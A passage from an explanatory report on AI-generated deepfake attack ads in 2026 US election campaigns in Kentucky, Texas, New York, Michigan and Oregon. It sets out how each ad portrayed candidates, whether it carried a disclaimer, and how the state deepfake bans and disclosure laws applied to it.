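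Omar and Ocasio-Cortez do not seem to have commented publicly. In January, Ocasio-Cortez had campaigned for a bill that would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes made without their consent (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates*, 2026), but the ad was suggestive rather than explicit. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said the ad violated the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. WKYU thought it unclear whether the ad met that law's definition, and scenes of holding hands and checking into a hotel would also fit it poorly.

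There is no report that either candidate asked stations to stop the ads, though stations can refuse an outside group's ad more freely than a candidate's. In March, Representative Andy Barr, another Kentucky Republican, who was running for the Senate, had tried to stop a super PAC's immigration ad by having a lawyer threaten the state's cable and broadcast stations with legal action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Barr seeks to thwart ‘patently false’ Kentucky Senate ad* (2026).

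### Kentucky's law

Kentucky's disclosure law had been in force since March 2025. Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe Introduces the Right of Publicity Act* said the bill would protect voters and candidates from AI-generated misinformation, but the remedy is narrow. Under the Kentucky Legislature's *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication*, a candidate can ask a court to order the sponsor to add a "clear and conspicuous" notice. The candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the ad used synthetic media, and a sponsor whose ad already has such a notice has a defence. Massie could have argued that a notice in small white letters was not conspicuous, but even if he had won, the ad could have kept running with a clearer notice.

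The law may not have covered these ads. The Kentucky Legislature's *Definitions for chapter* excludes any "independent expenditure", which another state law defines, according to LegalFix, as uncoordinated spending on a message that expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat. Many super PAC attack ads fit that description. However, Justia's *Definitions for chapter* (2025) shows that the other law deals with candidates for nonfederal office, so the exclusion may not extend to a race for Congress. A spokesperson for the state attorney general said only that campaigns could file a civil complaint if they believed the ads broke the law. Neither campaign appears to have done so.

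Gallrein's side would have had an extra problem in court because the law applies only to "realistic but false" recordings, and Herd had just called the foxhole ad a cartoon. Omar and Ocasio-Cortez had no obvious remedy under this law because a plaintiff must sue in the Circuit Court of her home county, and neither lives in Kentucky. The Kentucky Legislature amended the law effective 15 July, after the primary, but only to narrow the liability of media companies that alter an ad themselves.

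### The result

Gallrein led by 55% to 45% with 95% of the vote counted, according to The Washington Times (2026). The result can't show whether the AI-generated ads moved any votes, because voters saw such attacks on both men and other factors could also have influenced them. Trump had held a rally for Gallrein, and pro-Israel organisations had spent $9 million to unseat Massie, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump-backed Ed Gallrein defeats Thomas Massie in Kentucky*. Massie alluded to that money in his concession speech, joking that he was late because it had taken a while to find Gallrein "in Tel Aviv".

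### The satire defence

MAGA KY does not seem to have defended the ad in public beyond calling it "satirical" in its notice. Kentucky's definitions contain no exception for satire, so the word probably had little legal value there. It has some merit as an argument about fairness, because the narrator tells anyone listening that Massie's supposed infidelity is to a political movement. *Ad accuses Massie of being in a 'throuple' with Squad members* (2026), published by The Daily BS, a minor opinion site, described observers as split between seeing a dirty smear and seeing sharp, if juvenile, wordplay. Jokes about politicians as bedfellows are old, and a newspaper cartoon of the three at a hotel desk would probably have drawn few complaints.

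A cartoon still looks like a drawing to someone who misses the caption, but this ad imitated security-camera footage and tabloid photographs, which people expect to see when a politician really has been caught in an affair. A viewer who misses the notice sees Massie at a hotel with two women who are not his wife. If the sound is off, that viewer also misses the narrator's explanation. Even with the sound on, viewers could take "worse than adultery" to mean that Massie committed adultery and also did something worse.

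Massie's worry about older voters has some expert support. Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study ageing and deception at the University of Florida, told The Washington Times that AI images are so smooth that older brains process them easily and so accept them as real. Guilherme Ramos, who has studied how misinformation spreads, thought the greater danger was that AI makes false stories vivid and memorable, rather than that older people hadn't heard of AI. All three were drawing on general research rather than a test of this ad.

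The scene is false, but part of its point about Massie's record is true. Massie and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had put forward a resolution asserting Congress's power over war with Iran, and a statement from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office promised her vote for it. On that question Massie sided with a member of the Squad against Trump. But a romance caught by hidden cameras also suggests that they were concealing an alliance and wanted the same things. Massie's votes were public, and he ran an ad boasting about his opposition to government spending. A fiscal conservative and a progressive can also oppose the same budget bill for opposite reasons.

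An earlier MAGA KY television ad, which NOTUS described, attacked Massie's record without inventing a scene. It criticised his vote against Trump's tax and spending bill and named people it said the bill would benefit, such as police officers working overtime. Viewers could look up that vote and argue about its consequences. The lines that news outlets quoted from the throuple ad don't mention any votes. An invented scene can make a true point if viewers know it is invented and understand the point. The throuple ad's point was vague even to viewers who got the joke, and anyone who missed the joke was left with a false accusation.

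The foxhole ad is almost the reverse case. It had no apparent AI disclaimer, but few people would believe that Trump had fought in a battle beside Gallrein. The clip of Gallrein fleeing a rally is more plausible, so it needs a label more. Herd recognised the battlefield scene as a cartoon and was still offended, because he objected to the charge of cowardice. Even if calling an ad satire answers the complaint that it fooled people, the insult can still be unfair. The satire defence is especially weak for Omar and Ocasio-Cortez, whom MAGA KY put into a sexual joke about a quarrel between Republicans.

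## The Texas Senate race: ads against James Talarico and in the primaries

Candidates and outside groups used AI to attack people running for the US Senate in Texas from late 2025 until at least September 2026. Senator John Cornyn, the Republican incumbent, faced two main primary challengers, state attorney general Ken Paxton and Representative Wesley Hunt. The leading Democrats were Representative Jasmine Crockett and James Talarico, a state legislator and Presbyterian seminarian. Talarico won the Democratic primary in early March, and Paxton beat Cornyn in a runoff on 26 May. By late October, sponsors had spent $500 million on advertising of all kinds in the race, according to AdImpact figures in Shamy's *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (2026).

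### The primaries

Some of the early AI material was clearly cartoonish. Cornyn posted images and videos of Talarico as "Taxula", a fanged vampire clutching a tax bill, and of former congressman Beto O'Rourke as a stitched-together monster called "Franken-Beto". The Texas Tribune found these when it reviewed five months of candidates' ads on Facebook and YouTube. In December 2025, Crockett shared a video from the parody channel Diaper Diplomacy in which she and President Trump are babies and she accuses him of rigging Texas elections. On YouTube, the video had an "Altered or synthetic content" label.

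Paxton's January ad, in which an AI-generated Cornyn dances with Crockett, shows recognisable people in a scene that could have happened. "Publicly, they're opponents. Privately, they're perfectly in step," the narrator says. Paxton took the idea from a figure of speech, writing in his post announcing the ad that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner" and that she had called Cornyn her "best partner" in the Senate. Crockett's campaign told the television station KXAN that Paxton was attacking her for bipartisan work on opioids, fentanyl deaths and hunger, and that most voters would appreciate that work.

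The dance ad's AI disclaimer described some of the video as "satire that does not represent real events". It appeared only in the final seconds, in white text that the Dallas Observer jokingly put at "size 2.5 font". The Observer also wrote that hardly anyone could miss the use of AI, and The Texas Tribune pointed to unnatural movements and faceless people in the background. But Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that many people who are scrolling quickly mistake parody for the real thing, and that the makers are too often "happy if they're taken literally".

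Cornyn answered with an AI-generated parody of the song "Love Shack" that showed Paxton driving a convertible with two women labelled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", The Express Tribune reported. The ad played on allegations of infidelity against Paxton. Press accounts do not say whether it had an AI disclaimer. Viewers also saw an AI-generated Paxton preaching from a pulpit, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Why so many Texas campaign ads use AI despite deepfake ban* (2026), which did not name the sponsor. The AI attacks on Paxton that drew attention came during the Republican primary, not from Talarico's campaign.

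On 21 January Cornyn posted a video mocking Hunt, his other rival, as a "show dog" with the line "That dog don't hunt." The video showed a deepfake of Hunt parading around with a small Pomeranian and had no AI disclaimer. The Texas Tribune considered it more sophisticated than the other ads it had reviewed. Two detection tools gave a 99% probability that the makers had used AI, though the newspaper warned that such tools make mistakes. It also noticed blurred signs, an oddly folded American flag and an overly polished look.

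FP1 Strategies, which made Cornyn's Hunt video and "Name That Nancy", later confirmed to potential clients that it had used AI in the Hunt video, which the ad had not disclosed to voters. The firm advertised that Trent Wisecup had produced the video in one day, and it won four Reed Awards, which are prizes for political advertising. Paxton's clumsier dance ad had a small disclaimer, but the Hunt video had none, even though it was more realistic and so needed one more.

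Crockett's best-known use of AI was meant to promote herself. On 8 February she released an ad called "Texans don't back down. We rise.", which ends with her standing among a huge crowd of supporters. The Texas Tribune checked the closing image with Google's Gemini, which identified it as made with Google's AI. Many of the faces and bodies in the crowd are blurred, while Crockett and the people closest to her are sharp. The newspaper said it could not be completely certain because of the video's quality.

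Crockett's campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" and union labour, but did not say whether it had used AI. Neither The Texas Tribune's nor Daniel Dale's CNN coverage of the dispute mentioned an AI disclaimer. The Washington Examiner listed the ad among those that critics found more misleading than obviously fantastical ones. That criticism has some merit, even though the ad does not fabricate anyone's words, because a crowd suggests how much support a candidate has and nothing marked this one as a joke. But Crockett also presented herself in the ad as a "warrior", and some viewers may have taken the crowd as equally symbolic.

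### The NRSC's "dramatic reading"

On 11 March, about a week after Talarico won his primary, the NRSC released an 85-second online ad in which a deepfake of him reads his old social media posts. The Texas Tribune reported that Republicans had started circulating the posts as soon as he became the nominee, especially his 2021 declaration that "God is nonbinary". All but one of the posts in the ad dated from 2021. The other, from 2013, was about a march he had attended as a teenager.

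The fake Talarico also comments on the posts, and Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico had ever said these extra lines. Readers can tell the posts from the added comments by using the transcript that the NRSC published with the ad.

| What Talarico had posted | What the NRSC had him add |
|---|---|
| "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." | "Oh I remember this one" before it, and "So true, so true" after it |
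| His office was the first in the history of the Texas Capitol to put pronouns on its official business cards, as a way to welcome transgender Texans. | "Oh I love this one too!" |
| He had told Christians who used scripture to justify bullying transgender children that "in my faith, God is non-binary". | "Oh this one is touching." |
| As a white man he was "susceptible to the same radicalization", but he had learned about equality and inclusion when young. | "Should have been a preacher." |
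| A video reminded him of being the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004. | "Oh and best for last!" |

A second voice repeats selected words from the posts. After the line about terrorism, it says only "white men", omitting "radicalized", the word that limits Talarico's claim to extremists. The NRSC also omitted the word in its press release, saying he had called "white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. In the same release, a spokeswoman accused him of "advocating for open borders", although none of the posts in the ad mention the border.

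Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor who had criticised the disclaimer on the Schumer video, told Dale that the face and voice were "very good". He noticed a slight mismatch between sound and picture but called the ad "hyper-realistic" and did not think most people would immediately know it was fake. He also thought that seeing a candidate read the posts "lands differently" from reading them, so the ad could reasonably be considered deceptive even if every post was real.

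The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in a bottom corner for almost the whole ad. They were slightly larger and darker for about three seconds near the start and for the last five, but smaller and fainter for the minute or more in which the fake Talarico speaks. Farid, who examines manipulated media for a living, missed them on his first viewing. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more positive about the disclaimer, which she saw as a sign that campaigns were starting to use synthetic media openly. Farid's experience suggests that viewers can miss a disclaimer even when it is on screen for nearly all of an ad. The narrator's introduction of a "dramatic reading" also hints that the performance is staged, but not that the Talarico on screen is fake.

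The NRSC defended the ad the same way it had defended the Schumer video. An unnamed person familiar with its thinking told Dale that the words were Talarico's and that the committee had only "visualize[d] them for voters using a modern tool". The person had no comment on the lines the NRSC had added. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought the First Amendment probably protected the ad because its makers were "not falsifying what he said", according to The Dallas Express. Chandler's description is fair for the posts but not for the praise, which the NRSC added.

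Much of the ad's effect comes from the praise, which makes Talarico appear to endorse his old posts today. Someone reading a dated post can wonder whether the politician still agrees with it or would word it the same way now. In the ad, a synthetic Talarico who looks as he did in 2026 calls a five-year-old post "so true" and another "touching". Talarico may well have stood by much of what he had written, but the NRSC had no evidence that he found the posts delightful. Its "own words" defence would have been much stronger if it had run the same posts in the same synthetic voice without the commentary.

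Talarico's campaign criticized his opponents rather than answering each post. His spokesman, JT Ennis, said that Cornyn, Paxton and the billionaires behind them were "scared of James Talarico", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). Ennis told Dale that the Republican candidates were making deepfakes "to mislead Texans" while Talarico was uniting them.

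### Citizens for Sanity's June ads

In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity released six ads with AI-generated content over several days, all mocking Talarico. In the most widely seen, which lasts 15 seconds, a deepfake of Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings "My Favorite Things" with new words about boys in white dresses, girls on hormones and "changing the gender of all your offspring". The group paid six figures for an advertising campaign featuring this deepfake, the Washington Examiner reported. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, reports that the ads had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times by 22 June, including repeat viewings. Neither article mentions an AI disclaimer on the ads. Citizens for Sanity did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

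Tuquero compared the ads' claims with Talarico's record and found that the song inaccurately suggests he supports changing children's gender. In an interview on 8 June, he had said that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. His statement counters the line about "all your offspring", but it does not cover hormone treatment, which the song also mentions. The group's claim that he "loves trans children" came from a 2023 podcast, in which the host asked him what he loved besides his family and friends. He named the transgender children who had come to the state Capitol the day before "to advocate for their humanity". In the full exchange, he was admiring them for speaking up and did not mention medical treatment.

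Another ad shows Talarico at a border fence, rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome" as tattooed men with guns cheer. In a Democratic primary debate in January, he had compared the southern border to a porch that needed both a "giant welcome mat" and "a lock on the door". He then said the country could "keep out people who mean to do us harm", according to the fuller quotation in an earlier PolitiFact check, but the ad shows him welcoming such people.

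Two of the ads stay closer to Talarico's own words. In one, a woman discusses a new language called "Talarico", mocking his use of "neighbors with a uterus" instead of "women" when talking about reproductive issues. Tuquero confirmed that he had used the phrase. The other ad shows him as a dishevelled street preacher, with a woman hurrying three children past him. The sign around his neck reads "God is nonbinary", which is an accurate quote. In the same ad, he declares that Jesus was "a radical feminist" who helped him "reckon with my whiteness, my masculinity". Tuquero's article does not address whether Talarico really said this.

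Few people would think Talarico had really put on the dress and sung the song. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, thought the ad unlikely to fool most viewers, unlike the NRSC's. But viewers who know that the performance is fake may still believe what the lyrics imply about his policies. An AI disclaimer would not correct this, because it tells people only how the sponsor made the pictures. This kind of distortion also doesn't depend on AI. Paxton's campaign had already run an ad in May that quoted Talarico's remark about the welcome mat but left out the lock. Citizens for Sanity used the same misleading quotation and added an AI-generated gang of armed men.

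Texas Governor Greg Abbott also shared an image on 9 June that appeared to show Talarico as a woman. Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of it, according to Gemini. Ennis told PolitiFact that Paxton and "special interests in DC" were distorting Talarico's likeness because they couldn't rely on facts. Talarico's campaign now faced a problem that *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) described as common among Democrats. Responding to an AI-generated ad draws more attention to it, but if the candidate ignores it, voters may believe it.

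### The ads from August onwards

In August a new ad showed an AI-generated Talarico as a doctor preparing to operate on a young child. Raw Story's *'Jail time' calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) reported that some viewers wanted its makers prosecuted. *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), in the LGBTQ magazine The Advocate, apparently describes the same ad, which it calls "Daisy" and attributes to an unnamed conservative organisation. The Advocate took the operation to be gender transition surgery. If so, the ad showed Talarico performing a procedure that he had said in June he opposed for minors, which is more serious than exaggerating his position because it reverses it.

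Paxton's campaign released its own deepfake, "King James", in early September to coincide with a Republican convention in Dallas, according to the San Antonio Current. The deepfaked Talarico writes in a Bible, partly in crayon, and the AI disclaimer does not appear until 20 seconds in. He begins, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary," then says that God created six genders, that Jesus was a "radical feminist" and that he himself is "a Christian who hates Christianity". A narrator calls him "wrong for Texas" and "wrong for America", and then the real Paxton appears and says he approved the message.

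Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) praised Paxton for using "James Talarico's own words", but also called the speech a "fictional monologue". Both descriptions are partly right. FactCheck.org's *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* (Gore, 2026) found that the fake Talarico repeats several of the real Talarico's statements, some without their context.

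The Advocate traced three of the remarks to their sources. Talarico later explained that when he called God nonbinary, he meant that God is beyond gender, which fits his mainline Protestant background. The ad puts the line into the opening of Genesis, which makes it sound as if he wants to rewrite scripture. The "six genders" remark comes from a 2021 debate in the Texas legislature, when he discussed variations in human chromosomes and the complexity of biological sex. He had also called himself a Christian who hates Christianity, but added that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus's teachings more radical than any political or economic philosophy. The ad leaves out that explanation, which makes the remark sound more like a rejection of his religion than a criticism of it.

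The Advocate asked Paxton's campaign why it had not used authentic video of Talarico and got no answer. Talarico had made some of his most quoted comments in public, whereas the NRSC had no footage of Schumer's remark about the shutdown. Kreps told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to let the quotations "speak for themselves", since AI was unpopular with voters on both the right and the left. Genuine clips could still have been selectively edited, but they would have shown Talarico in different places and at different times, so viewers could have seen that the remarks did not come from a single speech.

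News reports do not give the cost of the doctor ad or of "King James". The pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. planned to spend at least $10 million on the Texas race, half of it for Paxton and half against Talarico, according to a federal filing that Reuters reviewed and The Advocate described. The filing did not show how much of that, if any, would go to AI-generated ads.

### The 30-day ban on deepfake videos

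In 2019, Texas became the first state to ban deepfakes in campaigns. Section 255.004 of the state's *Election Code* makes it an offence to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication or distribution "within 30 days of an election", with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law defines such a video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person performing an action that did not occur. The offence is a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail.

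The law did not protect Talarico, because he was running for a federal office. Under another section of the election code (Public.Law, *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006*), the whole title on campaign funds and advertising "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government". The Houston Chronicle and other outlets read this as excluding federal races altogether. The wording refers to candidates, not races, so a prosecutor could perhaps argue that it does not exempt an outside group such as Citizens for Sanity. There is no sign that anyone tried this argument, despite the calls for jail time in August.

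Even without the federal exclusion, the ban would not have covered most of these ads because they came out too early. It applies in the 30 days before an election, a period that began on 4 October for the general election. The NRSC released its video in March, Citizens for Sanity posted its ads in June, and Paxton's ad came out about eight weeks before the vote. Cornyn's video of Hunt appeared about six weeks before the primary. A prosecutor might have had a case against a sponsor who kept distributing an old ad during the 30 days. Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that by the time the ban starts, much of the damage is "already going to have been done".

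A prosecutor would also have to prove intent to deceive. A sponsor could cite an AI disclaimer or the absurdity of the scene as evidence that it did not intend to deceive anyone. The law applies only to video, so it would not cover a radio ad like Brian Shortsleeve's, which used a cloned voice.

It is uncertain whether the courts would uphold the law. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2023), a Texas appeals court struck down a neighbouring provision of section 255.004 that makes it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign communication. The court found that provision too broad under the First Amendment, the National Law Review reported, and a higher court agreed to review the decision. The case did not involve the deepfake ban, but a defendant charged under the ban could make a similar argument, since it also punishes political speech because of its content.

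A candidate in a different Texas race did invoke the ban. In September Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint over two AI-generated attack ads from the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick, according to Freemon and Dial (2026), in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick*. Leggio (2026) reported in *In lieutenant governor race, Vikki Goodwin says Dan Patrick ads are illegal* that Patrick's side called the ads obvious parodies. The law does cover Goodwin's race, which is for a state office. But news of her complaint came on 22 September, 42 days before the election. Whatever Patrick intended, the ban seems not to apply to the ads unless he kept distributing them after 4 October.

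In April 2025 the Texas House tried to strengthen the law by passing a bill to require a disclosure on political ads with substantially altered images, sound or video, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The bill, by Dade Phelan, a Republican and former House speaker, stalled in the state Senate. "I get duped. We all do now," Phelan told the Houston Chronicle in March 2026. Opponents of regulation told the newspaper that the ads were clearly fake and no different from other political satire, which the First Amendment protects.

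Talarico's own bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, would have removed the 30-day limit, so that a deepfake video made to deceive voters would be a crime at any time of year, and created a lesser offence. The free-speech group FIRE objected that the bill and its companion in the state Senate could turn memes and satire into crimes, and that the only safeguard was a government-mandated warning label. The bill failed along with the others. Even if it had passed, the exclusion for federal candidates would probably have kept it from helping Talarico in 2026, because it amended the same section of the code.

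### Talarico's answer and the result

Talarico cited this record when he responded to "King James". In a short video, he said he had tried to ban deepfakes "because they are misleading" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). He added, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." Ennis told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his backers were using AI to "literally put words in James' mouth". Neither reply acknowledged that some of the words were Talarico's. By calling the whole ad a lie, Talarico avoided having to explain his remarks about God and gender again.

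His own attacks on Paxton seem to have been conventional. In August he launched his first negative television ad of the race, a 30-second spot about corruption allegations. The Texas Tribune did not report any use of AI in it. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached Paxton in 2023 for alleged abuse of office, but the state Senate acquitted him on every charge.

CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) projected that Talarico had won the 3 November election. He was the first Democrat Texans had elected to the US Senate since 1988, according to Cobler's *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026). The deepfakes may have reduced his vote even though he won. Polls that The Advocate cited in September had put him anywhere from five points ahead of Paxton to one point behind, but Texans had already seen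 the NRSC's video and the June ads by then, so there is no clean measurement of his support before the deepfakes to compare with the result.

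## Ads tested against state disclosure laws: New York, Michigan and Oregon

New York, Michigan and Oregon have disclosure laws, which let sponsors run AI-generated ads if they tell the audience about the AI, while Texas has a 30-day ban. Critics filed complaints about particular ads in all three states in 2026. As of early December, no resulting penalties had been reported.

### New York: Bruce Blakeman's videos

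Bruce Blakeman, the executive of Nassau County on Long Island, used AI throughout his campaign against Governor Kathy Hochul. Newsday counted at least 17 videos he posted between 1 January and 17 July that appeared to contain AI-generated content, according to Hughes (2026), in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*. His ads often paired Hochul with Zohran Mamdani, the Democratic mayor of New York City, and showed them as "South Park" characters, thieves, furniture movers or basketball players. Others showed a synthetic Hochul robbing a bank, gambling away taxpayers' money at poker, or calling a man offering her crack a "nice young man", according to Cruz (2026), in *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads*.

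New York law requires anyone who distributes a political communication with "actual knowledge" that it contains "materially deceptive media" to add a notice in easily readable type. The notice must read "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated" (Cole, 2026, *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*). The law exempts satire and parody. In January Hochul said she would move to ban AI-generated depictions of candidates in the 90 days before an election, but the state still had no ban in August.

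On 10 August, 85 days before the election, Jay Jacobs, the chair of the state Democratic committee, complained to the state Board of Elections. He wrote that the ads used Hochul's image to show her saying and doing things she had not (Kovac, 2026, *State Democratic chair files complaint against Blakeman over AI campaign ads*). Hughes found that many of the videos had a disclosure at the end, but some had none. Jacobs also objected that Blakeman was paying for the ads with public matching funds from the state's campaign finance programme, and argued that the board could not let a campaign draw that money while flouting the election law. A spokesperson for the board declined to comment.

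In July, Blakeman had defended the ads as humorous in ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026). On the day of the complaint, his campaign posted another video without a disclaimer, and he said at a campaign stop in Queens, "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny — so what's your problem? Get a life." He promised to keep using AI. His spokeswoman did not address the law, saying only that Hochul wanted to distract voters from taxes and utility bills.

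The 43-second park video came out on 1 September, three weeks after Jacobs's complaint, so the complaint cannot have been about it. In the video, a synthetic Hochul and Mamdani introduce themselves while strolling on a sunny day. They also garden, ride bicycles and talk as if they are colluding to make the state unaffordable. A voice-over calls Hochul a "political delusion pill". Cole compared the video to a commercial for prescription medicine, which it is evidently meant to parody. In his post, Blakeman listed the "real side effects" of the pair's policies, including 48 utility rate increases and businesses leaving the state.

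Goldin wrote that the video did not mention AI "despite a New York law requiring such disclosures". However, a missing notice violates the law only if the video is materially deceptive and is not satire. Blakeman can reasonably argue that a mock drug commercial is satire. But Goldin also observed that the video looks at first like a typical campaign ad, and someone who scrolls past after five seconds would see only the governor and the mayor in a park. Blakeman's claim that "everybody knows" is also hard to reconcile with his campaign's decision to put notices on many of its other videos, and if the claim were true, adding one to the park video would have done him little harm.

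By early December neither the board nor a court appears to have ruled on the complaint. Blakeman faced no visible consequence before the vote, and in mid-October *Voter vigilance key as AI election misinformation gets more realistic* (Ashley, 2026) still described AI-generated election content in New York as increasingly common. The ban that Hochul proposed might have been easier to apply to the park video, because officials might not have had to decide whether it deceived anyone. But a 90-day window would have opened on 5 August, too late to cover any of the 17 videos in Newsday's count.

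### Michigan: the ads against Abdul El-Sayed

In Michigan's Senate race, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed faced Mike Rogers, a former Republican congressman. The outside group Front Line Action ran an ad against El-Sayed with AI-generated scenes of cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). The ad had an AI disclaimer.

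EconoTimes also described a federal filing of 14 September that lists $92,187.50 in independent spending against El-Sayed, with $80,000 for media and $12,187.50 for production. The material reached the public on 12 September. The filing does not identify a specific ad, so the figure may not be the cost of the ad with the cards. Outside groups reported spending $127.4 million against El-Sayed, according to Semblen's *Michigan Senate 2026 ads* (2026), an analysis of 430 ads in the contest. The filing accounts for less than a tenth of 1% of that.

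Rogers's own campaign seems to have used AI mainly to flatter him. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes a video the campaign released in which he fights crime like a superhero and rescues a cat. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* reports that he also went viral for an AI image that made him look more muscular. Press coverage does not appear to describe any AI-generated attack on El-Sayed by Rogers's campaign itself.

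Michigan requires a disclosure when a campaign ad uses AI or "materially deceptive media". Front Line Action seems to have complied, and there is no report of a complaint about its ad. The notice told viewers that the scenes were synthetic, as the law intended, but this did little for El-Sayed because the ad could still suggest that he sympathised with terrorists.

An ad in the Michigan governor's race obeyed the state's disclosure law while using the required disclaimer to mock a Democrat. On 9 June Aric Nesbitt, a state senator then seeking the Republican nomination, posted a video with the words "Justice is coming", in which he drives a tractor towards the fallen figure of the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer. At the end, a deepfake of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, says that Michigan law requires her to tell viewers that AI generated the entire video and that it "depicts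 speech and conduct that did not occur". The disclaimer was obvious to anyone who watched to the end. Hermani (2026) reported in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* that the ad shocked some viewers.

Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative who co-sponsored the law, credits it with preventing worse ads. He told Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, that the makers of one crude parody could easily have produced something realistic and damning about the same people. The law may have steered sponsors towards obvious jokes. But sponsors may instead have found that outlandish videos get attention, since Blakeman and Lockwood also made them and left the notices off some or all of them.

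By 13 July AI-generated ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in Michigan, Hermani reported. This was probably one that a supporter of Bridget Brink had filed three weeks earlier with the state's Bureau of Elections. Brink, a former ambassador to Ukraine, was a Democratic candidate for the House. Michigan Values PAC had spent $365,000 on cable ads calling her "Donald Trump's handpicked ambassador". The complaint alleged that the group had used AI, without disclosing it, to alter footage of Trump so that he seemed to be holding a portfolio with her picture in it.

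It is unclear whether the group used AI at all. Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026) reported that one detection tool rated the video as probably human-made and another found no strong signs of AI. Brink nevertheless called the ad an AI deepfake and blamed a Democratic rival, Matt Maasdam, and his "dark money allies". The group had registered only a month earlier and did not answer the outlet's questions. The phone number on its federal paperwork led to a compliance firm in Washington. The bureau does not appear to have announced a decision before the August primary or since.

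An editor could have pasted a photograph into Trump's hands with 1990s software, and viewers would have been just as misled. Scott Babwah Brennen, the New York University researcher, told Jackson that AI-specific laws in general have this weakness. He argued that if lawmakers are worried about deceptive content, it should not matter whether the maker used AI, Photoshop or an actor. Under a technology-neutral rule, the bureau would not have faced the question about AI, but it would still have had to decide whether the picture misled anyone, since Trump really had nominated Brink as ambassador to Slovakia in 2019.

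### Oregon: Jonathan Lockwood's primary videos

Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide, ran in the Republican primary for Oregon's 5th congressional district, which the Democrat Janelle Bynum represented. He posted a series of AI-generated videos to social media without disclaimers. In one, Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform, a reference to the several McDonald's restaurants she used to run. She hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room and says, "Don't let me down." In another, she and Governor Tina Kotek menace terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. Kotek's eyes glow red, Bynum has claws, and blood pours from the mouth of a goat statue. VanderHart reported that this second video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by 8 July.

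Oregon's Senate Bill 1571, passed in 2024, requires campaign communications that include "synthetic media" to disclose that the image, sound or video has been manipulated. The law took effect before the 2024 election but was not tested until 2026. On 15 May, four days before the primary, Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different congressional district, asked the Secretary of State's office to investigate Lockwood. Lockwood lost the primary to Patti Adair, a county commissioner, who won 60% of the vote.

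The office publicly confirmed its investigation in early July, seven weeks after the primary. It told VanderHart that it had begun looking into the videos after Doyle's request, but Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* dates the start of the investigation to July. In August the office told Axios that its investigation was continuing. The investigation appears to have had no outcome by early December, more than six months after the complaint.

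Lockwood denied breaking the law. In a written response to election officials, he pointed out that the law exempts satire and parody, and he seemed ready to argue that nobody could mistake his videos for real life. He also called the complaint "frivolous" censorship under an unconstitutional law that "the Democrats" had passed to stifle speech, though the bill passed both chambers with broad bipartisan majorities. His constitutional argument is stronger, since courts have struck down similar laws in California and Hawaii.

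Lockwood's strongest argument comes from the law's definition of synthetic media. The law covers a depiction that "a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" but that shows something that did not occur. A reasonable person would recognise Kotek but would not believe that she had glowing eyes or took part in the ritual. The wording is loose, so Doyle's side could reply that recognising her is sufficient.

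A late version of the bill on the Oregon Legislature website adds a second condition. The altered material must give a reasonable person a materially different impression from "the unaltered, original version". This works well for a doctored recording, which an investigator can compare with the original, but is harder to apply to a video generated from a typed description, which may have no original. The drafters seem to have had doctored recordings in mind. A court could still read the condition more generously, but Lockwood's lawyer could contest this point too.

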